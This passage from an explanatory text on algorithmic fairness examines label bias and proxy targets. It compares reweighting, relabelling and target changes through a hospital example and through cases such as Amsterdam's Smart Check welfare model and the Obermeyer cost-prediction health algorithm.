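Their reweighting method gives each record a weight that depends on its group $a$ and its recorded label $y$:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(\tilde{Y}=y)}{P(A=a,\ \tilde{Y}=y)}$$

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. After weighting, the groups have equal recorded base rates.

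In the running example, 280 of the 2,000 people have a recorded need for care. If recorded need were unrelated to group, 140 of them would be in group B. Only 80 are, so each of those 80 records gets a weight of 140/80 = 1.75. The other 920 records in group B each get 860/920 = 0.93. In group A, the weights are 0.70 for recorded cases and 1.08 for the rest.

In version 1, the weights make the 80 recorded cases among group B's 200 look-alikes count as 140 people and the other 120 count as 112. This raises their score from 0.40 to 140/252, or about 0.56, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the hospital selects all 200. Needy people in group A still score 1 because they all have a recorded need. But if the hospital had recorded only 50 of the 200 cases in group B, the weights would have raised the score from 0.25 to only 0.475, and the hospital would still have selected none of them.

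In version 2, the weights don't change the scores. None of the 920 people without clinic records has a positive label that could be given more weight, so they still score 0. The 80 people with records still score 1.

In a model that can treat the groups separately, as this one does, reweighting has the same effect as moving the thresholds. The weights multiply the odds of a recorded need by 1.75/0.93 = 1.87 for everyone in group B and by 0.65 for everyone in group A, so a threshold of 0.5 on the new scores is equivalent to thresholds of 0.35 in group B and 0.61 in group A on the old ones. Reweighting adds no information about individuals and does not change their order within each group.

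*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of ten firefighters, seven white and three Hispanic, who took a promotion exam. The candidates with the highest and lowest combined scores, 92.8 and 76.9, are both white, and both were promoted. The lowest scorer's promotion looks more questionable, since all four rejected candidates scored higher, but the formula gives both records a weight of 0.84 because it uses only group and label.

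Saini and colleagues also searched for better weights with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful sets of weights and recombines them over many rounds. Across eleven datasets, the search often found a better balance between accuracy and fairness than the formula, most clearly when the aim was demographic parity. But it still gave the same weight to every record with the same group and label, so it could not single out suspicious records either.

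### Changing labels by formula or by checking

Kamiran and Calders call their relabelling method "massaging". It turns some negative labels in the disadvantaged group into positive ones, and the same number of positive labels in the other group into negative ones. If the recorded base rates differ by $d$ and the groups have $n_A$ and $n_B$ members out of $n$, the number of changes in each group is

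$$M = d \cdot \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n}.$$

To choose which labels to change, the developer trains a model on the existing data and looks for borderline cases. In Kamiran and Calders' example, companies accepted four of five men and two of five women, so changing one label in each group makes the acceptance rates equal. The developer relabels the rejected woman with the highest estimated chance of acceptance (40%) as accepted, and the accepted man with the lowest (69%) as rejected. The developer makes these changes without checking whether either original decision was wrong.

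For the hospital, $M$ is 60. In version 1, the needy people without a recorded need have the highest scores among group B's negatives, so all 60 changes in group B happen to be correct, while all 60 in group A are wrong. The needy people in both groups now score 0.7, and the hospital selects all 400 of them, although its data still contain 120 false labels. In version 2, the 920 people without records all score 0, so the hospital has to pick 60 of them at random. About eight of those will need care, so the method corrects about eight labels, adds about 112 errors, and doesn't change whom the hospital selects.

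In their experiments, Kamiran and Calders found that massaging and a form of resampling that copies and drops borderline records first each greatly reduced the gap in selection rates with little loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, but concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when a biased process produced those labels.

Examining patients again takes longer but does not rely on a guess about who was misjudged. In version 1, the hospital would have to find only 21 of the 120 missed people. Correcting their labels would give 101 of the 200 look-alikes a recorded need and raise their score to just over 0.5, so the hospital would select them all. Staff would have to check about 160 of group B's 920 negative files if they chose at random, but only 21 if they started with the files that score 0.4 and have no recorded need, because all of those are missed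 cases.

Adding more records collected in the old way would not help, because the hospital would fail to record 60% of the new cases too and the score would stay at 0.4. More cases help when a group has too few for the model to learn from.

### Weighting toward assumed true labels

Some lawyers regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data, which is one reason Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, prefer weights. They also derive their weights from an explicit theory of how the labels became biased. It has two assumptions. The true labels satisfy the chosen fairness measure, and the person or process that assigned the recorded labels stayed as close to the truth as a certain amount of bias allowed. For demographic parity, this implies that the bias changed everyone's odds in a group by the same factor. If $\eta(x)$ is the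 true chance of the outcome for someone with inputs $x$ and $\tilde{\eta}(x)$ is the chance of a positive recorded label, then

$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = e^{\lambda} \cdot \frac{\tilde{\eta}(x)}{1-\tilde{\eta}(x)}$$

for everyone in that group. The unknown number $\lambda$ measures the bias, and Jiang and Nachum find it by trial:

1. Set $\lambda$ to zero and train a model with equal weights.
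2. Compare the group's selection rate with the rate for everyone.
3. Increase $\lambda$ if the group's rate is too low, or reduce it if the rate is too high.
4. Give the group's positive records a weight of $e^{\lambda}/(1+e^{\lambda})$ and its negative records a weight of $1/(1+e^{\lambda})$, then retrain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

Kamiran and Calders' formula equalizes the labels once, without checking the predictions. Jiang and Nachum's procedure keeps adjusting the weights until the predictions meet the fairness measure. They prove that with the right $\lambda$, training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how much weight different kinds of people receive.

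The proof depends on the first assumption. A developer who uses the method with demographic parity as the measure assumes that the groups' true base rates are equal, which is the "we're all equal" assumption that Friedler and colleagues described.

Both versions of the running example have equal true base rates, but neither fits the theory exactly. In version 1, people who certainly need care have a 40% chance of a positive label, and no constant factor turns certainty into 40%. The method would still produce the right decisions, because the 80 recorded cases outweigh the 120 unrecorded ones once $e^{\lambda}$ exceeds 1.5. In version 2, the 12-point gap in selection rates would remain however large $\lambda$ became.

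Jiang and Nachum tested the method on a fault they had created. They took a standard collection of handwritten digits, picked 20% of the training images at random and labelled them all "2". They then ran the method with 10% as the correct share of 2s.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 97.85% |
| Faulty labels, no correction | 88.18% |
| Faulty labels, adjusted outputs | 89.79% |
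| Faulty labels, constraint during training | 94.05% |
| Faulty labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.16% |

This is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The errors were random, every image still showed which digit it was, and the researchers knew the correct share of 2s. In a dispute about bias, people usually disagree about what the correct share is.

The method's results on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret. On census data about income, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004, but the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Some of the extra errors are corrections of false labels if the theory is right, but they are mistakes if the groups really differ. We can't tell which is true from these benchmarks because they contain only the recorded labels.

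### When the inputs are missing too

Suppose in version 2 the hospital sends nurses to visit everyone in group B and corrects all 120 labels. It can now help those 120 people directly. But a model trained on the corrected labels still can't pick out next year's needy patients, because everyone without clinic records gets the same score of 0.13.

Finding the people who need care but have no records takes a new measurement. Suppose a short questionnaire flags 90% of people who need care and 5% of those who don't. Among the 920 people without records, it would flag 108 who need care and 40 who don't. With correct labels, the model would give all 148 a score of 108/148, or 0.73, and the hospital would select them. It would then reach 188 of the 200 people in group B who need care. Without corrected labels, the questionnaire wouldn't help, because none of the 148 has a recorded need and the model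 would still score them 0.

| Correction | Needy people selected in group B, version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 |
| Reweighting or resampling by the formula | 200 | 80 |
| Relabelling by the formula | 200 | 80 |
| Correcting labels by examining people | 200 | 80 |
| The questionnaire, with the old labels | 0 | 80 |
| The questionnaire and correct labels | 200 | 188, plus 40 healthy people |

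The bank in Kamiran and Calders' example has the same difficulty. Reweighting could stop its model from using ethnicity as a stand-in for family support, but the bank would still not know which applicants' families could help.

### When the recorded rates are correct

The weights did no harm in the hospital because the groups truly had equal base rates. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested Kamiran and Calders' formula on cases where the rates differ and every label is correct. They simulated populations of 10,000 people in two groups. The outcome depended on group membership and on three other inputs that had the same distribution in both groups. Group B's base rate was always 10%, while group A's was 7%, 10% or 13.5%. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of the six combinations, they trained models with and without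 the weights on 7,000 people, tested them on the other 3,000, and repeated the simulation 3,000 times.

When group A was a minority with the higher base rate, the weights narrowed the gap in false negative rates mainly by raising the minority's rate. Under logistic regression, a standard statistical model, the gap shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1. The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group, and this increase accounted for 74% of the reduction in the gap. The majority's rate fell by about two points. Because the majority was four times as large, that drop roughly matched the minority's additional missed cases in number, so the weights in effect moved missed cases from the majority to the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would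 have seen an improvement with no apparent drawback.

The cost falls on small groups because of how the weights shift the scores. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, they add a constant to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of everyone in group $a$:

$$\text{shift}_a = \log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid a)}{P(Y=0 \mid a)}$$

Applying this to the hospital's recorded labels gives the factors of 1.87 and 0.65 above. Each group moves toward the overall base rate, and a large group moves less because it makes up most of the total and is therefore already close to that rate. In the simulations, the group with the higher base rate moved by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority.

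The pattern held for all six kinds of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried, and the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. For a decision tree, the gap was only 0.3 points before weighting, and the weights created one of 4.3 points in the other direction. When the minority had the *lower* base rate, its false negative rate fell by 11.2 points and the majority's rose by 2.0.

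Such a shift can help or harm, depending on whether the recorded rates are accurate. Ionescu and colleagues illustrate this with postpartum depression. If a minority group has a higher true rate and doctors record every case, the weights lower the group's predicted risk, and more mothers go without help. If doctors instead screen the group less often, so that its recorded rate is too low, the same formula raises its predicted risk and may partly undo the under-recording. Researchers disagree about whether the true rates differ by race and ethnicity.

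The two errors can also hide each other. If a minority's true rate were 13.5% and doctors recorded only 74% of its cases, its recorded rate would be 10%. If the majority's recorded rate were also 10%, the formula would give every record a weight of 1 and change nothing. A hospital could estimate how many cases were missing from its records by screening a random sample of mothers in both groups.

Ionescu and colleagues suggest that group-specific thresholds would equalize false negative rates better, though they did not test this. They also caution that their simulated models could distinguish the groups only by the group field. The weights may have a less predictable effect when a model has to rely on proxies.

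### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam reweighted the training data for a model that had no group field, then tested the model on real welfare applicants. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants while catching a larger share of faulty applications. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and unannounced home visits, and more than half found nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation.

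Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest technical account of the algorithm, called Smart Check. The newsroom obtained the city's code and documents, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data. Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, and chose a type of model whose predictions are easy to inspect.

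The labels came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). City staff had decided which cases were "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted involved subjective interpretation. The people in the data were also unusual, because earlier staff had already picked them out as suspicious. More than 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

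The city chose to equalize what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by *everyone* in the group. It tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

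One set of figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model shows how much depends on the labels.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

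By these numbers, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. The model had partly learned a true pattern if that difference was real, but it had learned the staff's prejudice if they had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly. In either case, reweighting lowers the scores of the group with the higher recorded rate.

The developers gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. They tried to correct only the gap between these two nationality groups. After this reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the 2021–22 applications. Men still fared worse than women, and the disadvantage of full-time parents increased. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch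 applicants in how often a flag was wrong also widened substantially.

Before the pilot, the city wrote in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in the 2023 pilot, which ran from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

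This time the bias was reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than those of caseworkers. In November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. It abandoned the project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

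A cut-off set too low is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, only 7% of real applicants were, and nothing else differed. An applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people with at least an even chance, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.93. This calculation is rough because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and the true rate is unknown. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy. It finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. A different cut-off can change which group has more wrong flags, but nobody can tell whether it would have done so here without individual scores.

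Unreliable labels could explain why the first model was biased and why its predictions were weak. The training labels cannot by themselves explain the reversal, because the same reweighted model, trained on the same labels, had treated Western and non-Western applicants about equally in the earlier test. But the experts may have judged new applications differently in the pilot, where their verdicts had consequences, than in the earlier test, where they knew that nothing would happen to the people they judged. If the consequences made them more lenient toward some applicants, the measured bias would have changed even if the model had flagged the same kinds of people.

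A change in the population is also a plausible explanation, since more than a year separated the two sets of applications. Weights that suited one mix of applicants could have overcorrected in another, much as a parity constraint overcorrects when people are missing from the data. But overcorrection for nationality probably isn't the full explanation. Men still fared worse after the reweighting, but women fared worse in the pilot, even though the developers never reweighted by gender.

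Women's 22% higher risk of being wrongly flagged in the pilot could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women. The difference would be 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 3.1, so there might have been no real gap. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points with a margin of about 4.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation. The earlier test had its own sampling error, so comparing the two is even less certain.

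European privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports received only counts for one characteristic at a time. Lighthouse could not tell from these counts whether the applicants' features had changed, whether two investigators would have agreed about the same application, or how the model treated migrant women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by migration background could miss bias against subgroups like this. When the city tried to reproduce its own results, it could not recreate the original division into training and test data, and the figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

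The counts also don't show whether the first model's bias came from prejudiced labels, from the choice of whom to investigate, or from a real difference between applicants. To test for prejudiced labels, the city could have asked several investigators to judge a sample of the old files again without seeing the applicants' nationality. To test the choice of whom to investigate, it would have needed a sample of applications chosen at random rather than by caseworkers.

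## What if the model predicts the wrong outcome?

Better labels and fairer training do not help much if the hospital has chosen the wrong thing to predict. The hospital may predict a proxy target, such as spending, in place of need. If the proxy relates to need differently in each group, a model can predict it equally well for every group and still treat the groups unequally.

Suppose a chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in group A but only $1,600 in group B, because people in group B get less treatment for the same illness. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to someone in group A with four conditions and someone in group B with five. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost and $H$ the number of conditions, the model is calibrated for cost but not for health:

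$$E[C \mid R=r, A] = E[C \mid R=r, B], \qquad E[H \mid R=r, A] < E[H \mid R=r, B].$$

Predicting costs more accurately cannot close the gap in health, because this model already predicts them perfectly.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial product that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can seldom examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had the algorithm's scores, inputs and target, as well as the patients' later health records.

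The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

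At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 30% higher mortality.

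But the cost predictions were about equally good for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The two findings are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, work, child care, distrust and doctors' attitudes. In a randomized trial they cite, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

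An auditor who compared selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the model did not disadvantage Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to qualify automatically. But Black patients were sicker on average, with 1.90 active conditions against 1.20. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would also have approved cost as a target. Comparing costs between equally ill Black and white patients would have revealed the problem.

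### Changing the target

To test whether the target was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. The table shows which of the remaining patients each model placed in the top 3%, and that group's share of all patients' costs and illness.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
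|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected patients accounted for about 40% more of the recorded illness. They accounted for less of the total spending but almost as much of the avoidable spending, and the difference of half a percentage point could be due to chance. Avoidable spending matters more to a hospital that runs the programme to save money, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies.

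The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

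This is good evidence that the target was the main cause of the model's bias, because nothing else changed. The size of the reduction is less surprising, since the new index partly predicts what the researchers used to measure the bias. The test also used past data, so it could not show whether patients became healthier.

### Where the figure of 46.5% comes from

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Later accounts often credit this rise to changing the outcome the model predicts. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also credits replacing the proxy.

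The figure actually comes from a simulation that kept the original cost score:

1. Take a white patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it.
2. Compare their numbers of chronic conditions.
3. If the Black patient has more, give that patient the white patient's place.
4. Repeat until the patients at the margin are equally ill.

If the swaps follow the order of the scores, they have the same effect as giving each race its own cut-off, so the simulation is closer to threshold adjustment than to a new target. When the target was actually changed, the share of Black patients was 26.7%.

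The swaps don't change the order within each race, but a model that predicts illness can also move up sick patients of either race whom the cost score ranked low. A rule can select more Black patients without finding more illness, so a better model should not be expected to reach 46.5%.

### Comparing the fixes

The original score selected 17.7% Black patients. The table shows what different fixes would do to that share.

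| Fix | Black patients among those selected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for equal selection rates | 11.9% | Selects fewer Black patients, although they are sicker |
| Swaps until patients at the margin are equally ill | 46.5% | Needs data on illness and keeps the cost ranking within each race |
| Retraining on the hospital's own costs | 14.1% | Still treats low spending as low need |
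| Retraining on chronic conditions | 26.7% | Misses illness that nobody has recorded |

Demographic parity would have made the harm worse, because Black patients already had the higher selection rate. The effect of equal opportunity would have depended on what the hospital counted as a true positive. If it counted patients with high costs, equal opportunity would have equalized the share of high-cost patients selected in each group, not the share of sick patients.

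Separate cut-offs could help if the hospital based them on illness, as in the swap simulation. But it would need a measure of illness for its past patients, and with that it could train a better model. Cut-offs by race would also miss other people whose costs understate their needs. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) says the health system also spends less on poorer, rural and less-educated patients with the same conditions. A lower cut-off for Black patients would not help poor white patients in this position, but predicting illness could help both groups.

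The model retrained on the hospital's own costs selected an even smaller share of Black patients than the commercial score did. The two shares come from somewhat different sets of patients, so they do not prove that retraining made the bias worse, but they give no sign that it helped. A fairness constraint on errors in predicting cost would not have solved the problem either.

Leaving out some inputs can help even when the target stays the same. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the same hospital data. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the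 following year, and more Black patients. Past spending helps a model predict future spending, but using it also favours people who already get plenty of care.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. A hospital that cannot replace a vendor's cost score could therefore improve its choices by adding a second model that predicts illness.

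### What the new target still misses

A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed and recorded illness. In the hospital's data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year versus 4.94), although they had more chronic conditions. Doctors therefore had fewer routine opportunities to find new illness in Black patients, and the count may still understate their needs. Gulamali and colleagues' AEquity method also ranked chronic conditions above costs, but it too relied on what was in the records.

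The running example shows when a new target helps. Suppose the hospital had labelled people as needing care if their spending passed a certain amount, and only 80 of the 200 people in group B who needed care had spent that much. In version 1, suppose all 200 also have a diagnosis on file. If the hospital predicts diagnoses instead, they all score 1 and the hospital selects them. In version 2, the 120 people who have never seen a doctor have neither costs nor diagnoses, so they still score 0.

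Some missing diagnoses can be estimated. The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* describes an algorithm, tested on simulated data, that uses race and vital signs such as blood pressure to identify untested patients who were probably ill. It could help with patients who visited a clinic without being tested, but it has no data on people who never came.

Need may also be the wrong target. The hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and it assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. An extra nurse may do little for some very sick patients but keep others with fewer conditions out of hospital. To find out who benefits most, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by assigning some places at random.

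### Did the algorithms change in practice?

The 2019 paper did not name the manufacturer. Senator Ron Wyden identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, at a February 2024 hearing published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). The researchers said in 2019 that they were working with the company, without pay, to include the improvements in a future version of the algorithm.

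Five years later, Obermeyer wrote that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today". He added that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He believed that letters from Wyden and Senator Cory Booker to insurance executives had a great impact, but did not say which products had changed. According to KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*, he testified that it was unclear whether the original algorithm was still on the market.

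Little public evidence has appeared since then. Lecture slides by the economist David Autor, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), still end their account with the company's 2019 plans. Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in a June 2026 podcast episode, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* There seems to be no published comparison of whom hospitals selected before and after a change to the product, so the 84% reduction remains an experimental result.

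Obermeyer wants public programmes such as Medicare to pay only for algorithms whose developers state exactly what the algorithms predict, and to test those predictions on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. A company he co-founded offers free tests of this kind. Such a rule would exclude a cost model sold as a measure of need, but not an accurate model openly described as predicting costs, so the buyer would still have to decide whether cost was the right target.

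### When no better target is recorded

The hospital could switch to a better target because it already had diagnoses on file. Courts that want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime have no such alternative. Their risk assessment tools usually learn from later arrests or convictions, which depend on policing as well as on behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that police ticketed drivers at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people sped.

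A model that predicts arrests more accurately can predict crime less accurately. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences to get that record, and so may be less likely to offend again. But police are more likely to arrest them in future, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will give them a higher risk score.

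Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a condition for when an extra input does harm. Let $Y$ be actual offending and $\tilde{Y}$ recorded arrests. Let $f = E[\tilde{Y} \mid X]$ be the best prediction of arrests from a person's age and arrest record, $X$, and let $g = E[\tilde{Y} \mid X, Z]$ be the best prediction that also uses the neighbourhood, $Z$. Their result is equivalent to

$$E[(g-Y)^2] - E[(f-Y)^2] = E[\mathrm{Var}(g \mid X)] - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(g, Y \mid X)].$$

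If the right-hand side is positive, adding the neighbourhood makes predictions of crime worse. The variance is never negative, so this happens whenever the neighbourhood changes the predictions but people with higher predictions are no more likely to offend than others with the same age and record. If the prediction is linear in $Z$, including the neighbourhood helps only if it is more than half as strongly related to offending as it is to arrests.

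A court can measure how neighbourhood relates to arrests, but not to offending. One study of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county compared a model trained on age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The researchers had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it under different assumptions. The smaller model was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. The larger model was better when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The researchers could not tell from the arrest data which assumption was true.

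An agency in this position can try to measure the true outcome for a small sample, even if the sample is too small to train a model. It can also check whether its choice of inputs is still justified under a range of plausible assumptions, and leave out inputs with no direct connection to the risk. Or it can predict a narrower outcome. A court has its own records of whether defendants return for their hearings, so it can predict missed hearings without relying on arrests, although it still would not know who is dangerous.

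Adjusting thresholds, adding a fairness constraint or reweighting the data would not show who committed crimes if the data only records arrests. To correct for this, each method would need an assumption about how arrests relate to crime in each group. A model with equal error rates across groups when predicting arrests could still have unequal error rates when predicting offending.

Sometimes the better choice is not to use a model. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it, would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved and could hide them. They see it as a warning sign if ethnicity or another demographic characteristic influences nearly every input, or if earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.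 Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already includes a go-or-no-go decision, and they want audits to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.

An agency should compare the model with the process that would replace it, because without the model people would still have to make the decision, often from the same arrest records. Amsterdam dropped a welfare model that had learned from subjective labels and returned to caseworkers, who had biases of their own. But if an agency cannot check the target even on a small sample, and plausible assumptions about the missing outcome would change who counts as high-risk, it has no sound basis for telling a judge that one defendant is more dangerous than another.

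## How can one test whether a fix reached the cause?

A fix that repaired the faulty step can look the same as one that only closed the gap when a team checks them on the data it used to build the model. Six tests help tell them apart, though a fix can pass any one of them and still have missed the cause. In each test, the team should run the old model alongside the fixed one to see what the fix changed.

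### Use a cleaner outcome

A model trained on biased labels looks good when its owners test it on labels with the same bias. In simulations from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the model stayed calibrated to the labels however strongly they were biased, but its scores moved further from the true probabilities as the bias increased.

The most direct test is to find a more trustworthy label for people outside the training data and calculate each group's error rates with both that label and the recorded one. The fix passes if the gap between the groups' error rates also narrows under the more trustworthy label and the model finds more of the neglected group's real cases. If the gap narrows only under the recorded label, the fix has fitted the model to a faulty measure.

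Very few datasets contain both biased labels and true outcomes. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, made one from data on high school students that included whether each had passed an exam. They gave participants descriptions of the students and asked them to guess the results. The guesses stand in for a biased decision-maker's labels, and the exam results are used as the truth. Some fairness methods that did well under the usual evaluation did not do well when tested against the exam results.

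Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the same 856 students in *ABCFair*, a benchmark of fairness methods. They trained models on the guesses and scored them against both the guesses and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, which is the trade-off most studies report. They were *more* accurate on the exam results, as Favier and colleagues say earlier experiments on synthetic data had also found. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so a team that had only the guesses would have chosen badly. These findings are averages over five random splits of a small dataset, so the general reversal is more credible than the exact ranking of any two methods.

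*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* found a similar reversal in data collection. It compared five ways of choosing whose labels to collect next, one of which picks the people the model is least sure about. In the paper's experiments, that method looked the fairest to men and women when judged by the observed labels, but was the least fair when judged by the outcome of real interest.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the developer first writes a short program describing how the labels went wrong. The program might state, for example, that a lender rejects 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. During training, a neural network estimates the true outcome, the program converts that estimate into a prediction of the recorded label, and the network adjusts until these predictions fit the records.

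In version 1 of the running example, the program would encode the hospital's failure to record 60% of group B's cases. If $h$ is the network's estimate of true need, the predicted chance of a recorded need is $0.4h$. The share of the 200 look-alikes with a recorded need is 0.4, so $h$ must be 1 and the hospital selects them all. In version 2, none of the 920 people without clinic records has a recorded need, so the network sets $h$ to 0 for all of them, and the 120 who need care still don't get it.

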